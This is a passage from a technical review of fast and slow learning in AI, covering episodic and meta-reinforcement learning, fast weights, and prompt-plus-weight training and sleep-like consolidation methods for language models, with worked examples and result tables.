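In Anand and Precup's agent, slow learning gives each task a better starting point, but the agent then learns no faster than an ordinary TD learner. In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) argue that slow learning can also speed up later learning, producing an agent that masters a new task in a handful of tries. They further argue that fast learning always depends on earlier slow learning.

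The paper is about two speeds of learning, as CLS theory is. Its title echoes Kahneman's book, and some summaries mistakenly describe the paper as a contrast between habit and planning. It mentions those only in passing, mostly in a discussion of the brain.

### Two causes of slow learning

Early deep reinforcement learning, which trains multilayer neural networks using rewards, needed enormous amounts of practice. DQN, for example, had to play Atari games for more than 200 hours to reach scores that a person reaches in two (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, *Neural Episodic Control*, 2017). Botvinick and colleagues give two reasons for this.

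One reason a neural network learns slowly is that it has to change its weights in small steps. Large steps would overwrite earlier learning, so a network that finds a winning move by chance needs many more updates before it plays that move reliably.

The other is weak inductive bias. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to interpret new data. Suppose a learner considers 1,000 possible rules, and each observation eliminates half of those that remain. It needs about ten observations to find the right rule. A learner that starts with eight candidates needs three, but it will never find the right rule if that rule is not among the eight. A general-purpose neural network can fit almost any pattern, so it starts with far more than 1,000 candidates.

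Episodic reinforcement learning avoids learning in small steps by storing experiences and looking them up. Meta-reinforcement learning gives a network stronger assumptions by training it on many related tasks.

### Acting on remembered returns

An episodic agent keeps a record of the states it has visited and the return that followed each one. To value a new state, it averages the stored returns and gives more weight to states that resemble the new one. Suppose the delivery robot reaches an unfamiliar junction that resembles three it remembers, with similarity weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The returns after those junctions were 10, 0 and 5, so the robot estimates

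value = 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5

An agent that keeps separate records for turning left and turning right can compare the two actions. A single experience can change its behaviour at once, because the experience adds one record without changing the others.

Slow learning changes the network's weights. Two junctions may look alike to a robot's camera because both have blue walls, though one leads to the post room and the other to a dead end. A network that has gradually learned which features matter for reward will represent the two differently, so the robot will draw on more relevant memories.

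*Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent, MFEC, that needed hardly any slow learning. For each action in each state, it stored the highest return it had ever obtained. In a new state, it estimated each action's value as the plain average of the returns stored for the most similar states (11 in the Atari tests). One version used a fixed random formula to compress each screen into 64 numbers. The other used features from a network trained beforehand on images from a million frames of random play. The two versions did about equally well on most of the Atari games.

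MFEC initially learned faster than DQN and two stronger agents of the time on all five Atari games tested, though some of those agents later overtook it on Q\*bert and River Raid. Atari suits the method because the same screens often recur. MFEC found an exact match in 10% to 60% of its lookups, depending on the game. In Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional environments, it found one in fewer than one in a thousand lookups, yet it still quickly learned to collect apples. A conventional agent eventually collected them more efficiently.

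Pritzel and colleagues added slow learning to this design in Neural Episodic Control (NEC). A network turns each screen into a list of numbers called a key, and the agent stores the key with an estimate of the return. The network changes slowly, so old keys remain usable, while the stored estimates can change quickly. If the agent meets exactly the same key again, it applies the running-average rule with a high learning rate. To value a new state, it finds the 50 nearest keys and calculates

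similarity = 1 / (squared distance + 0.001)

for each of them, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. If there were only three keys, at squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their weights would be about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the robot's case.

The table shows median scores across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Prioritised Replay is a DQN that replays surprising experiences more often.

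| Frames of play | DQN | Prioritised Replay | MFEC | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

NEC led for the first 20 million frames, but Prioritised Replay had overtaken it by 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play. Part of NEC's early lead came more from how the agents handled rewards than from memory. To keep training stable, DQN and similar agents, unlike NEC, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so they could not tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, they tended to collect small items, while NEC chased the enemies, which are worth more points.

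These results only partly support Botvinick and colleagues. The MFEC in this table used the fixed random formula, so none of its features came from slow learning, yet it was about 30 points ahead of DQN after 10 million frames. NEC's learned keys may explain its further lead of nine points, although NEC also calculates its stored returns differently. Botvinick and colleagues point out that episodic agents have a built-in bias, the assumption that similar states call for similar actions. They also describe evolution as the slowest learning process and the source of animals' built-in biases. But if the work of evolution or of an engineer counts as slow learning, hardly any result could contradict the claim that fast learning depends on it.

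### When the best return was luck

Storing the highest return can make an agent overvalue actions whose outcomes are random. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one action always earns 10, while another earns 20 half the time and −10 the other half. The second action is worth 5 on average, but an agent like MFEC stores a value of 20 for it and keeps choosing it. More experience doesn't help, because the stored value can never fall. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is unsuitable for random environments. They tried storing the latest return instead, but this did worse in early tests. NEC avoids the problem because its stored values can fall as well as rise.

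*Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) argues more broadly that agents such as MFEC and NEC generalise poorly, and proposes that episodic memory and a DQN can make up for each other's weaknesses. In its method, EMDQN, remembered returns improve the network's training targets, but the agent chooses actions using only the network. Two later designs also use the memory to choose actions.

#### CTDL

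Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, pair a network with a small memory in an agent called CTDL. The memory is a self-organising map, a grid of units that each hold one state and a value for each action. The agent finds the unit closest to its current state and calculates

value = η × memory's value + (1 − η) × network's value

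The number η is near 1 when the unit closely matches the state and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If the memory's value is −1, the network's is 0.5 and η is 0.8, the combined value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7.

The larger the network's TD error, the further the closest memory unit moves towards the current state, so the memory comes to hold states whose values the network estimates poorly. In a grid where the goal lies above the starting point, for example, the network can learn that moving up is good. If some squares along the way carry penalties, the memory can record those exceptions without changing the general rule.

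CTDL did better than DQN on most of 50 random ten-by-ten grids. Its memory had 36 units, while DQN's replay buffer could hold 100,000 experiences. DQN did better on a grid with a clear path straight up to the goal, as Blakeman and Mareschal had predicted, but CTDL did better once there were obstacles to avoid. When an obstacle appeared halfway through training, CTDL's performance also fell less than DQN's.

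In ablations, CTDL did much worse when the TD error no longer changed which states the memory held, but preventing the memory from replaying its contents to the network made little difference. The agent therefore gained mainly from consulting its memory when it acted, whereas CLS theory emphasises the hippocampus's role in training the neocortex.

DQN learned to balance a pole on a cart faster than CTDL did, but less steadily. A version of CTDL for continuous actions outperformed a standard agent at driving an underpowered car up a hill. In all these tasks, a state consists of two to four numbers, so the similarity between states is much easier to judge than it is with images.

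#### Two-Memory RL

Yang and colleagues' agent, 2M, combines MFEC with a DQN but uses only one of them in each episode. The chance of using MFEC starts at 90% and gradually falls towards 10% as the DQN improves. Both parts learn from all the agent's experience. In tests, the agent uses whichever part earned more reward over its last 50 training episodes.

On four of five MinAtar games, 2M did at least as well as MFEC, DQN and EMDQN. On the fifth, Asterix, it did better than MFEC and DQN but worse than EMDQN. In most games, it came to prefer the network to the memory. In Breakout, it kept preferring the memory. There, the memory reached a return of 6 when it could also learn from the network's games, and only 3 when it could not.

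Sharing experience could also do harm. In Asterix, a single wrong move can end the game, so the memory may keep repeating a risky sequence that once happened to succeed. The network learned less well when much of its training data came from the memory's games.

The slow learner helps the memory in CTDL by marking which states to remember, and in 2M by finding better returns to record. Neither hybrid's memory depends on features that the network has learned.

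### Learning how to learn

Botvinick and colleagues illustrate their second remedy with a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one with food beneath it. The food stayed with the same object for six rounds, though the objects sometimes swapped sides. Then he brought out a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one try to learn which object had the food. If the first object they chose had food, they stayed with it, and if not, they switched. They could not have known in advance which new object was right, but they had learned that the food would stay with the same one.

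Two teams gave neural networks a similar kind of experience in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). Both used a recurrent network, which passes its internal activity from one step to the next. The weights are its lasting knowledge, and the activity is a temporary memory of what has just happened. Training consists of two loops:

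1. The program picks a task at random from a large family and clears the network's activity.
2. In the inner loop, the network works on the task. At each step it receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and its activity changes as it finds out what works.
3. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, so that networks like this one earn more reward over a whole task.
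4. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and give the network new tasks, which it must learn through its activity alone.

The total reward includes what the network earns while still exploring, so the outer loop favours weights that make the network explore efficiently, and in effect trains a learning procedure.

#### A bandit with linked arms

A bandit is a gambling machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. Wang and colleagues used one with two arms whose probabilities add up to 1, so if the left arm pays 70% of the time, the right arm pays 30%. Each episode lasts 100 pulls, and the probabilities change with each new episode.

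Suppose the left arm's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it has paid on three of the first five pulls. The best estimate of its probability is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 57%. The best estimate for the right arm is then about 43%, although the player has never tried it. If the two arms were independent, the best estimate for the right arm would still be 50%, and the player might need several pulls to test it. A player who knows about the link doesn't need to test the right arm separately, because every pull gives information about both arms.

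The network's inputs did not describe the link between the arms, but with its weights frozen it chose as if it were using that link. On new bandits with linked arms, networks trained on linked arms outperformed networks trained on independent ones. When Wang and colleagues removed rewards from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, so it must have been learning from them during each episode. The published results average the best five of 100 training set-ups, so a typical run would probably do worse.

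The procedure a network learns can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it. In another game of five pulls, one arm paid 5 and nine others paid 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but the amount identified the arm that paid 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, although it paid 0.55 on average and a random choice among the other ten would have averaged 1.4. It then collected 5 on each of the remaining four pulls.

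If the payoffs changed during an episode, the network adjusted faster when the changes were frequent, as if it were raising the learning rate of a running average. It did better than a standard learner with the best fixed rate. In a task that psychologists use to distinguish habit from planning, the network's choices looked like those of a planner, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues note that other explanations are possible.

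#### Longer tasks

Duan and colleagues tested their network on bandits with more arms. With ten independent arms and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for this problem, and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so the design could carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

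In a second test, the network had to use only images to find a target in a maze it had never seen. It reached the target in 52.4 steps on average the first time and 39.1 the second. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again.

### Recognising a task that returns

A meta-trained network loses what it learned about a task when the program clears its activity. If the same task comes back later, the network has to explore it again. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, address this by adding an episodic memory. At the end of a task, the agent stores its internal state together with a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears, it retrieves that state and mixes it into the current one:

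new state = *i* × input + *f* × previous state + *r* × retrieved state

Here *i*, *f* and *r* are gates, sets of numbers between 0 and 1 through which the network controls how much each source contributes.

In one experiment, the agent played bandits with ten arms, one of which gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%. It had only ten pulls per episode, so finding the good arm could use up most of them. Each bandit had a handwritten character as its cue, drawn differently each time the bandit returned. The agent lost less reward to bad choices with each return, while an agent without the memory did not improve. The weights were frozen during these tests, so the improvement came from stored states.

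This combines Botvinick and colleagues' two remedies. The agent can learn a new task quickly because of its meta-training and resume an old one because of its memory. However, the method needs a recognisable cue. The experimenters also emptied the memory after every 100 episodes, so the test does not show how well the method works over a long period with many tasks.

### The Adaptive Agent

Bandits and small mazes are much simpler than most tasks people learn. DeepMind used meta-reinforcement learning to train its Adaptive Agent (AdA) in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Each task has a goal and may have rules about how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules and has to discover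 them by experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory.

AdA uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which can look back over a stored record of recent steps. The largest single-player run drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful, so the program selected the ones the agent could currently learn the most from.

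AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the test tasks, none of which had appeared in training. In one task, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. The DeepMind team also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with people on them. Both AdA and the people improved over successive trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported delays in the game's response.

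Even 13 trials take less than nine minutes. Before it could adapt this quickly, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than a century of continuous play. It is therefore a good example of fast learning that depends on slow learning, but the slow learning takes so much experience that the agent saves experience overall only if it goes on to learn a great many new tasks.

Increasing the pool of tasks in the slow stage from 200 million to 25 billion raised scores on new tasks, especially for the larger of two models and on the tasks where agents scored worst. A plain recurrent network like those of 2016 failed to adapt in this world, but letting it look back at earlier steps recovered most of the transformer's performance. The team compared designs using one training run each, because it had found little variation between runs.

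### When a new task is unlike the old ones

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why this training works and where it should fail. If every payout probability was equally common in training, then among the bandits whose left arm paid on three of its first five pulls, that arm pays on the sixth pull in 4/7 of cases. A network trained to predict the next result will therefore do best if it learns to predict a 4/7 chance of a payout. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives the same answer, although nobody programmed the rule into the network.

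For an ideal learner of this kind, there is a limit to how much it can lose by not knowing which task it faces. The total extra prediction error, measured in bits, is at most

log₂(1 / share of the training tasks that match the new one)

The limit is 3 bits if one training task in eight matches the new one, and about 10 bits if one in 1,000 does. These numbers match those in the earlier example of a learner that eliminates half its candidate rules with each observation. If no training task matches, the formula gives no limit. Ortega and colleagues assume in their analysis that the true task is among those the learner considers.

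Wang and colleagues found that training on bandits with linked arms made networks worse at bandits with independent arms. Suppose a network trained on linked arms is given a machine whose left arm pays 80% of the time and whose right arm pays 90%. After a few pulls of the left arm, the network would act as if the right arm rarely pays, and might never try it. If it never did, it would miss about ten payouts over 100 pulls.

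The match does not have to be exact. In the same study, networks trained only on easy linked bandits, where one arm gave a reward 90% of the time, also did well when the arms gave rewards 60% and 40% of the time. Duan and colleagues' maze network trained on five-by-five mazes and could still find the target in larger ones, but its second route was at least as short as its first in only 71% of the larger mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones.

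Even AdA's enormous pool of training tasks had gaps. The agent failed a task that people could solve, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required special training schemes. For instance, a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. But Hoppmann and Scholz find it hard to tell how far such abilities are genuine meta-learning. By their definition, a fair test uses whole tasks that the model did not see in training, which is hard to guarantee when the training data includes much of the text on the internet.

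## Slow weights and fast text in language models

A language model given three translated sentences in a chat can usually translate a fourth in the same style at once. None of its weights change, and it loses the style when the chat ends. Researchers who divide language models into a fast and a slow part start from this ability. The slow part is the model's weights, which take many small training steps to change, but the changes last. The fast part is the text in the context, which includes everything the model can read as it answers, such as instructions, examples and the conversation so far.

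The meta-trained networks of Duan and Wang also learned new tasks with their weights frozen, but they stored what they learned in patterns of activity that nobody could read. Text is easier to work with because a person or another program can edit it, save it and put it into a later conversation. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

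A language model's context holds a limited amount of text, and better instructions alone usually improve a model less than training its weights does. But training stores everything in the same weights, including details that matter for only one task, and this can damage abilities the model learned earlier.

### Fast weights before language models

The term "fast weights" comes from much older networks. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection two weights and added them together. One changed slowly and kept its value, while the other changed quickly and faded towards zero. When a second set of associations had damaged the first, practising a few of the old ones brought back the rest, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage. As Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, the same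 learning rule trained both sets of weights, with a different learning rate for each. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber went further and trained a slow network to write the weights of a fast one. For each input, the slow network produces a key, a value and a query, and the fast network calculates

new fast weights = old fast weights + value × key

output = fast weights × query

Suppose the slow network stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). The fast weights are then (3, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. If the second key were (0.8, 0.6), the fast weights would be (8.6, 4.2) and the same query would return 8.6. Overlapping keys interfere, much as overlapping patterns did in the penguin experiment.

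Transformers also use keys, values and queries. Irie and Gershman show that without softmax, the step that concentrates attention on the closest matches, a transformer's attention is exactly the fast-weight calculation. An ordinary transformer stores every key and value separately, so it can distinguish similar ones, but its memory grows with the length of the text. The text in the context therefore functions much like fast weights, although it changes no weights in the usual sense.

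### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, train the weights and the text together. They mention System 1 and System 2 as an inspiration, but their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), divides the system by how quickly each part changes, as CLS theory does. It searches for good prompts, the instructions that come before each problem, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model under those prompts. Both parts have the same objective, which is to maximise

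the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over problems *x*, prompts φ and answers *y*

Here *r* is the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers come from a model with weights θ, and the prompts come from a small set Φ. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts θ under one fixed prompt, while FST adjusts both θ and Φ. Every prompt counts equally, so if four prompts lead to correct answers 50%, 45%, 40% and 25% of the time, the average reward is 0.4.

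#### How GEPA finds prompts

The prompts come from an existing method called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. *GEPA* (2025) makes the case that a model can learn more from language than from a score. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever the mistake was, but a transcript of the attempt can show where the reasoning failed. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its collection, and the model uses it to attempt a few problems.
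2. A second language model reads the transcripts, diagnoses the failures and suggests an edit to the prompt. In FST this is GPT-5.2, whose own weights stay fixed.
3. GEPA scores the edited prompt on a separate set of problems.
4. The new prompt joins the collection, and GEPA discards prompts that others beat on every kind of problem.

The last step keeps the collection varied. Suppose the model solves 90% of problems about loops and 20% of problems about text with prompt A, and 40% and 80% with prompt B. B has the higher average, but GEPA keeps both because A is better on loops. It discards a prompt that scores 35% and 70%, since B scores higher on both.

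When the task was predicting a program's output, the search began with a four-sentence prompt about tracing the code carefully. By step 650 of training, the leading prompt had grown into a long list of warnings based on the model's mistakes. Several are prohibitions on making up a plausible number when a calculation gets long.

In the paper that introduced it, GEPA alone beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, by an average of 6% across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. In the longer experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, GEPA alone did worse than reinforcement learning. It raised an untrained model's accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2% on the program task and from 2.6% to 10.1% on a fact-checking task, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4% and 19.7%.

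#### The training cycle

FST alternates between the two kinds of learning:

1. The program collects the problems for the next six updates to the weights.
2. GEPA searches for prompts that suit the current model, starting from the previous cycle's set, and returns the best four or eight.
3. The model attempts each problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights. The prompts stay fixed for all six updates.
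4. The cycle starts again with the updated model.

Each update compares the eight attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.73 and the failed ones about −0.58, so the update makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The group includes attempts under different prompts, so the model also learns from successes that only some prompts produced.

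If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. To test whether prompts could help here, Tiwari and colleagues used a puzzle in which 25 branches lead away from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of 50 such puzzles in 16 attempts each. With reinforcement learning alone, its reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With FST, it began to earn rewards around step 50. Prompts written using feedback on where its paths went wrong had helped it solve a few puzzles, and it could then learn from those successes through reinforcement learning.

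### Speed, ceilings and drift

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function will return. In HoVer-hard, it writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Polaris is a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B was already too good at mathematics to improve much, so for this task Tiwari and colleagues started from the base version of the model and prepared it themselves.

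The table compares FST with reinforcement learning (RL) alone. A step is one update to the weights. The last two columns show the number of attempts at problems, including those GEPA uses to test prompts.

| Task | Steps FST needed to match RL's best | Fitted ceiling, RL | Fitted ceiling, FST | Extra attempts per step | Total attempts to match RL's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% | 45% | 51% fewer |
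| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% | 18% | 16% fewer |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% | 48% | 51% fewer |

A fitted ceiling is an estimate of where accuracy would level off if training continued. Tiwari and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each run's results and use its upper limit as the ceiling. This avoids judging a method by when its run happened to stop, but the estimate is uncertain. When they repeated the HoVer-hard test with the larger Qwen3-32B, RL's fitted ceiling was 19.9%, below the 21.0% its best checkpoint had already scored. FST's curve was still rising, so they set its ceiling no lower than its best score, 22.3%. The ceilings therefore differed by 2.4 points and the best scores by 1.3.

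With the 8-billion-parameter model, the observed gaps are also smaller than the gaps between the fitted ceilings, at two or three points compared with four to eight. After 1,100 steps on CodeIO, FST scored 43.7% and RL 41.4%. On HoVer-hard, FST's best checkpoint scored 22.9% and RL's scored 19.7%.

Tiwari and colleagues expected FST to change the weights less, because the prompts hold some of what the system learns about a task. They tested this by measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's. At equal accuracy, the divergence was up to 70% lower with FST than with RL alone, and 78% lower in the test with the larger model. Lower divergence usually goes with less forgetting. In their tests on sequences of tasks, FST also learned most later tasks better.

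The mathematics runs were an exception, because both methods produced the same drift at the same accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that the model they had prepared was worse at following instructions and so made less use of the prompts. They have not tested this explanation with a different starting model.

FST also did better than RL on open-ended medical questions, where another language model scored the answers against a list of criteria. After 500 steps, OLMo-3-7B scored 77.9% with FST and 74.6% with RL, and its KL divergence from the original model was 0.059 with FST and 0.071 with RL. The researchers removed the evolved prompts before measuring the divergence in this test, so it measures only the change in the weights. The FST system could differ more from the original model with its prompt in place.

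#### Equal steps and equal compute

Each step of FST takes more computation than a step of RL. On CodeIO, each RL step used 256 attempts, and FST used an average of 116 more to test prompts with GEPA. FST still needed about half as many attempts overall to match RL's best score, because it took a third as many steps. On mathematics, the reduction in steps was smaller, and the extra attempts used to test prompts offset nearly half of it.

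The difference in time is larger than the difference in attempts. A CodeIO step took 163 seconds with RL and 329 seconds with FST, but FST needed about a third as many steps to reach the same accuracy, so it took about two-thirds of the time. The saving could disappear on a task like mathematics, where FST would finish later than RL if each of its steps took more than 1.4 times as long as an RL step.

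Reusing GEPA's attempts as training data can reduce computation. On HoVer-hard, this supplied about 17,000 of the 77,000 attempts in the first 300 steps and cut the time per step from 66 seconds to 47, compared with about 60 for RL. However, the 47 seconds exclude GEPA's search time. Searching less often also saves computation, but accuracy suffers. When GEPA searched every 48 steps instead of every six, it accounted for only 6% of all attempts, and accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard.

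Unlike RL alone, FST also gets advice from GPT-5.2, a more capable model than the one being trained. The calls add little expense, at less than $10 per run, but some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.2's knowledge of programming or Wikipedia. Comparing the two methods by steps or attempts doesn't account for this.

### Nested Learning

FST still has only two speeds, and its text never becomes part of the weights directly. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that two speeds are too few. It compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the last few minutes but form no new lasting memories. A transformer's attention changes with every token it reads, while its feedforward layers, which hold much of its lasting knowledge, do not change after training. The model has no component that changes at an intermediate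 speed and could keep a new fact for a week or a month.

Behrouz and colleagues propose to classify each part of a learning system by its update frequency, or how often it changes. Under this classification, even ordinary training has more than one level. Many training methods use momentum, a running total of recent gradients that determines how the weights change. Behrouz and colleagues treat this total as a memory that learns from gradients as a network learns from data.

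Their continuum memory system replaces the feedforward layers with a chain of blocks that keep learning at different frequencies. With three blocks, the calculation is

output = block 3(block 2(block 1(input)))

Each block adds up its corrections over a stretch of text and then applies them all at once. Suppose three blocks change every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, respectively. After 100,000 tokens, the first has changed 100 times, the second ten times and the third once. If new text overwrites a fact in the first block, the second may still hold it, so the model can recover part of what it lost.

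In Hope, Behrouz and colleagues combine this memory with a network that learns how to update itself. They report promising results on learning new languages, answering questions about new material and finding facts in long texts. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, a summary for Google, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say the aim is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

A range of speeds does not achieve that by itself. In the example, all three blocks change together at token 100,000, so the same new text can overwrite a fact in all of them. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Language Models Need Sleep* and propose moving knowledge out of each block before it changes.

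### The sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents a way for deployed models to learn new facts. The model alternates between waking, when it takes in new text, and sleeping, when it works only with material it generates itself. Sleep has two stages, which Behrouz and colleagues compare to deep sleep and dreaming.

#### Moving knowledge to a slower block

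The first stage, consolidation, takes place whenever one of the faster blocks is due to change:

1. The program calculates the block's new weights but does not use them yet.
2. It sets up a second version of the model with those new weights and adds a small set of extra weights, called an expert, to the next slower block.
3. The second version trains to reproduce the outputs of the original. Only the new expert changes.
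4. The model adopts the new weights and the trained expert. The faster block then clears any experts it gained in earlier sleeps, which makes room for new ones.

The expert is small because it uses two narrow tables of weights instead of one large square table. In a layer that handles 4,000 numbers at a time, the square table would have 16 million weights, while two tables measuring 4,000 by 8 have 64,000 in total.

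Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and the student is usually smaller. In Knowledge Seeding, a form of distillation introduced by Behrouz and colleagues, the student has more weights than the teacher. It learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, both on text the teacher wrote and on text it wrote itself. Behrouz and colleagues found that this was not enough for the student to use what it had stored, so they added reinforcement learning. The student reads the start of a passage by the teacher, continues it, and is rewarded for matching the teacher's meaning and wording. If both continuations are 20 tokens long and it would take five single-token edits to turn the student's into the teacher's, the score for wording is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

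As with Anand and Precup's permanent values, knowledge reaches the slow part only after the fast part has learned it. But the permanent values keep changing, whereas the older weights in the slow block stay frozen during consolidation. The model therefore needs new weights for every sleep, which Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving in advance and switching on when needed. The slowest block has no slower one to pass its knowledge to, so it would presumably run out of capacity eventually.

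#### Learning to write useful practice

In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes its own training material about what it recently learned. It adds a randomly chosen expert as it writes, so that unrelated knowledge can mix with the new. The program keeps the dreams that would change the weights most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A dream gets a reward of 1 if its copy does better on a test, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to teach the model to write more useful dreams. Most of this procedure comes from SEAL, an earlier method for models that generate their own training data.

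In the main test of both stages, models answered questions about facts from passages they had studied but could no longer access. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
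| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming. Increasing the levels of memory from two to four added only 0.8 points with one passage and 1.9 with 200, so two speeds worked nearly as well as four on this test. Sleep also solved 80% of a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test used only eight held-out tasks.

More levels helped in other experiments. In one, models read material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training, one after the other, and then translated from both into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost most of its gains from the material. Hope did better with each additional stage of consolidation, and with three it translated almost as well as when it had learned each language separately. More stages also helped on long documents, while updating the slowest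 block more often lowered performance. But each stage adds training and weights as well as another speed, so these results do not isolate the effect of speed.

Consolidation alone also improved mathematical reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 73.8% to 79.2%. The best competing method, which also has the model learn from its own outputs, reached 76.6%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so this difference is less than one problem. On the 2025 AIME, the score rose by only 0.9 points.

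#### Sleep that writes to fast weights

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses sleep for a different purpose, to store information from recent text before the model clears that text from its memory. The model combines attention with blocks that hold information in fast weights of the kind Schmidhuber introduced. During sleep, it goes over the recent text several times and updates the fast weights using a rule it learned in training. More passes improved its performance on synthetic puzzles and mathematics, most of all on problems that needed many steps of reasoning. Extra passes do not slow the model's answers, because they take place before the question arrives.

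## The case for a single learner, and what ablations show

Designers who add a second learner usually change other things too. DualNet also introduced a label-free loss, a different optimiser and extra training, and the sleep framework adds weights with each stage of consolidation. A sceptic can argue that the gains come from these other changes, all of which a single network could use.

The case for a single learner can start from the penguin experiment, in which interleaving was enough to protect a single network with a single learning rate. A computer can store in a file the facts to be interleaved, as FAME does for its slow learner. DER++, a single network with replay, came within two points of DualNet on the first task of the CTrL stream that later returns to that task. A single network can also use a better optimiser, train for longer or learn from its own outputs. On this view, a second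 learner is worth adding only if it still helps when the single network has the same advantages.

### DualNet's loss and optimiser

DualNet's ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component to see what it contributed, come closest to such a test. In one of them, Pham and colleagues kept both networks and changed only the slow learner's background training. They tried four self-supervised losses and ordinary classification, each with Look-ahead and with plain gradient descent. These are the 2022 paper's results on miniImageNet with the task given:

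| Slow learner's loss | Accuracy, plain | Forgetting, plain | Accuracy, Look-ahead | Forgetting, Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.0% | 3.3 | 73.2% | 3.9 |
| SimCLR | 71.5% | 4.2 | 72.1% | 4.1 |
| SimSiam | 70.6% | 4.9 | 71.9% | 4.2 |
| BYOL | 69.8% | 4.2 | 71.7% | 4.0 |
| Classification | 68.5% | 5.5 | 71.0% | 6.3 |

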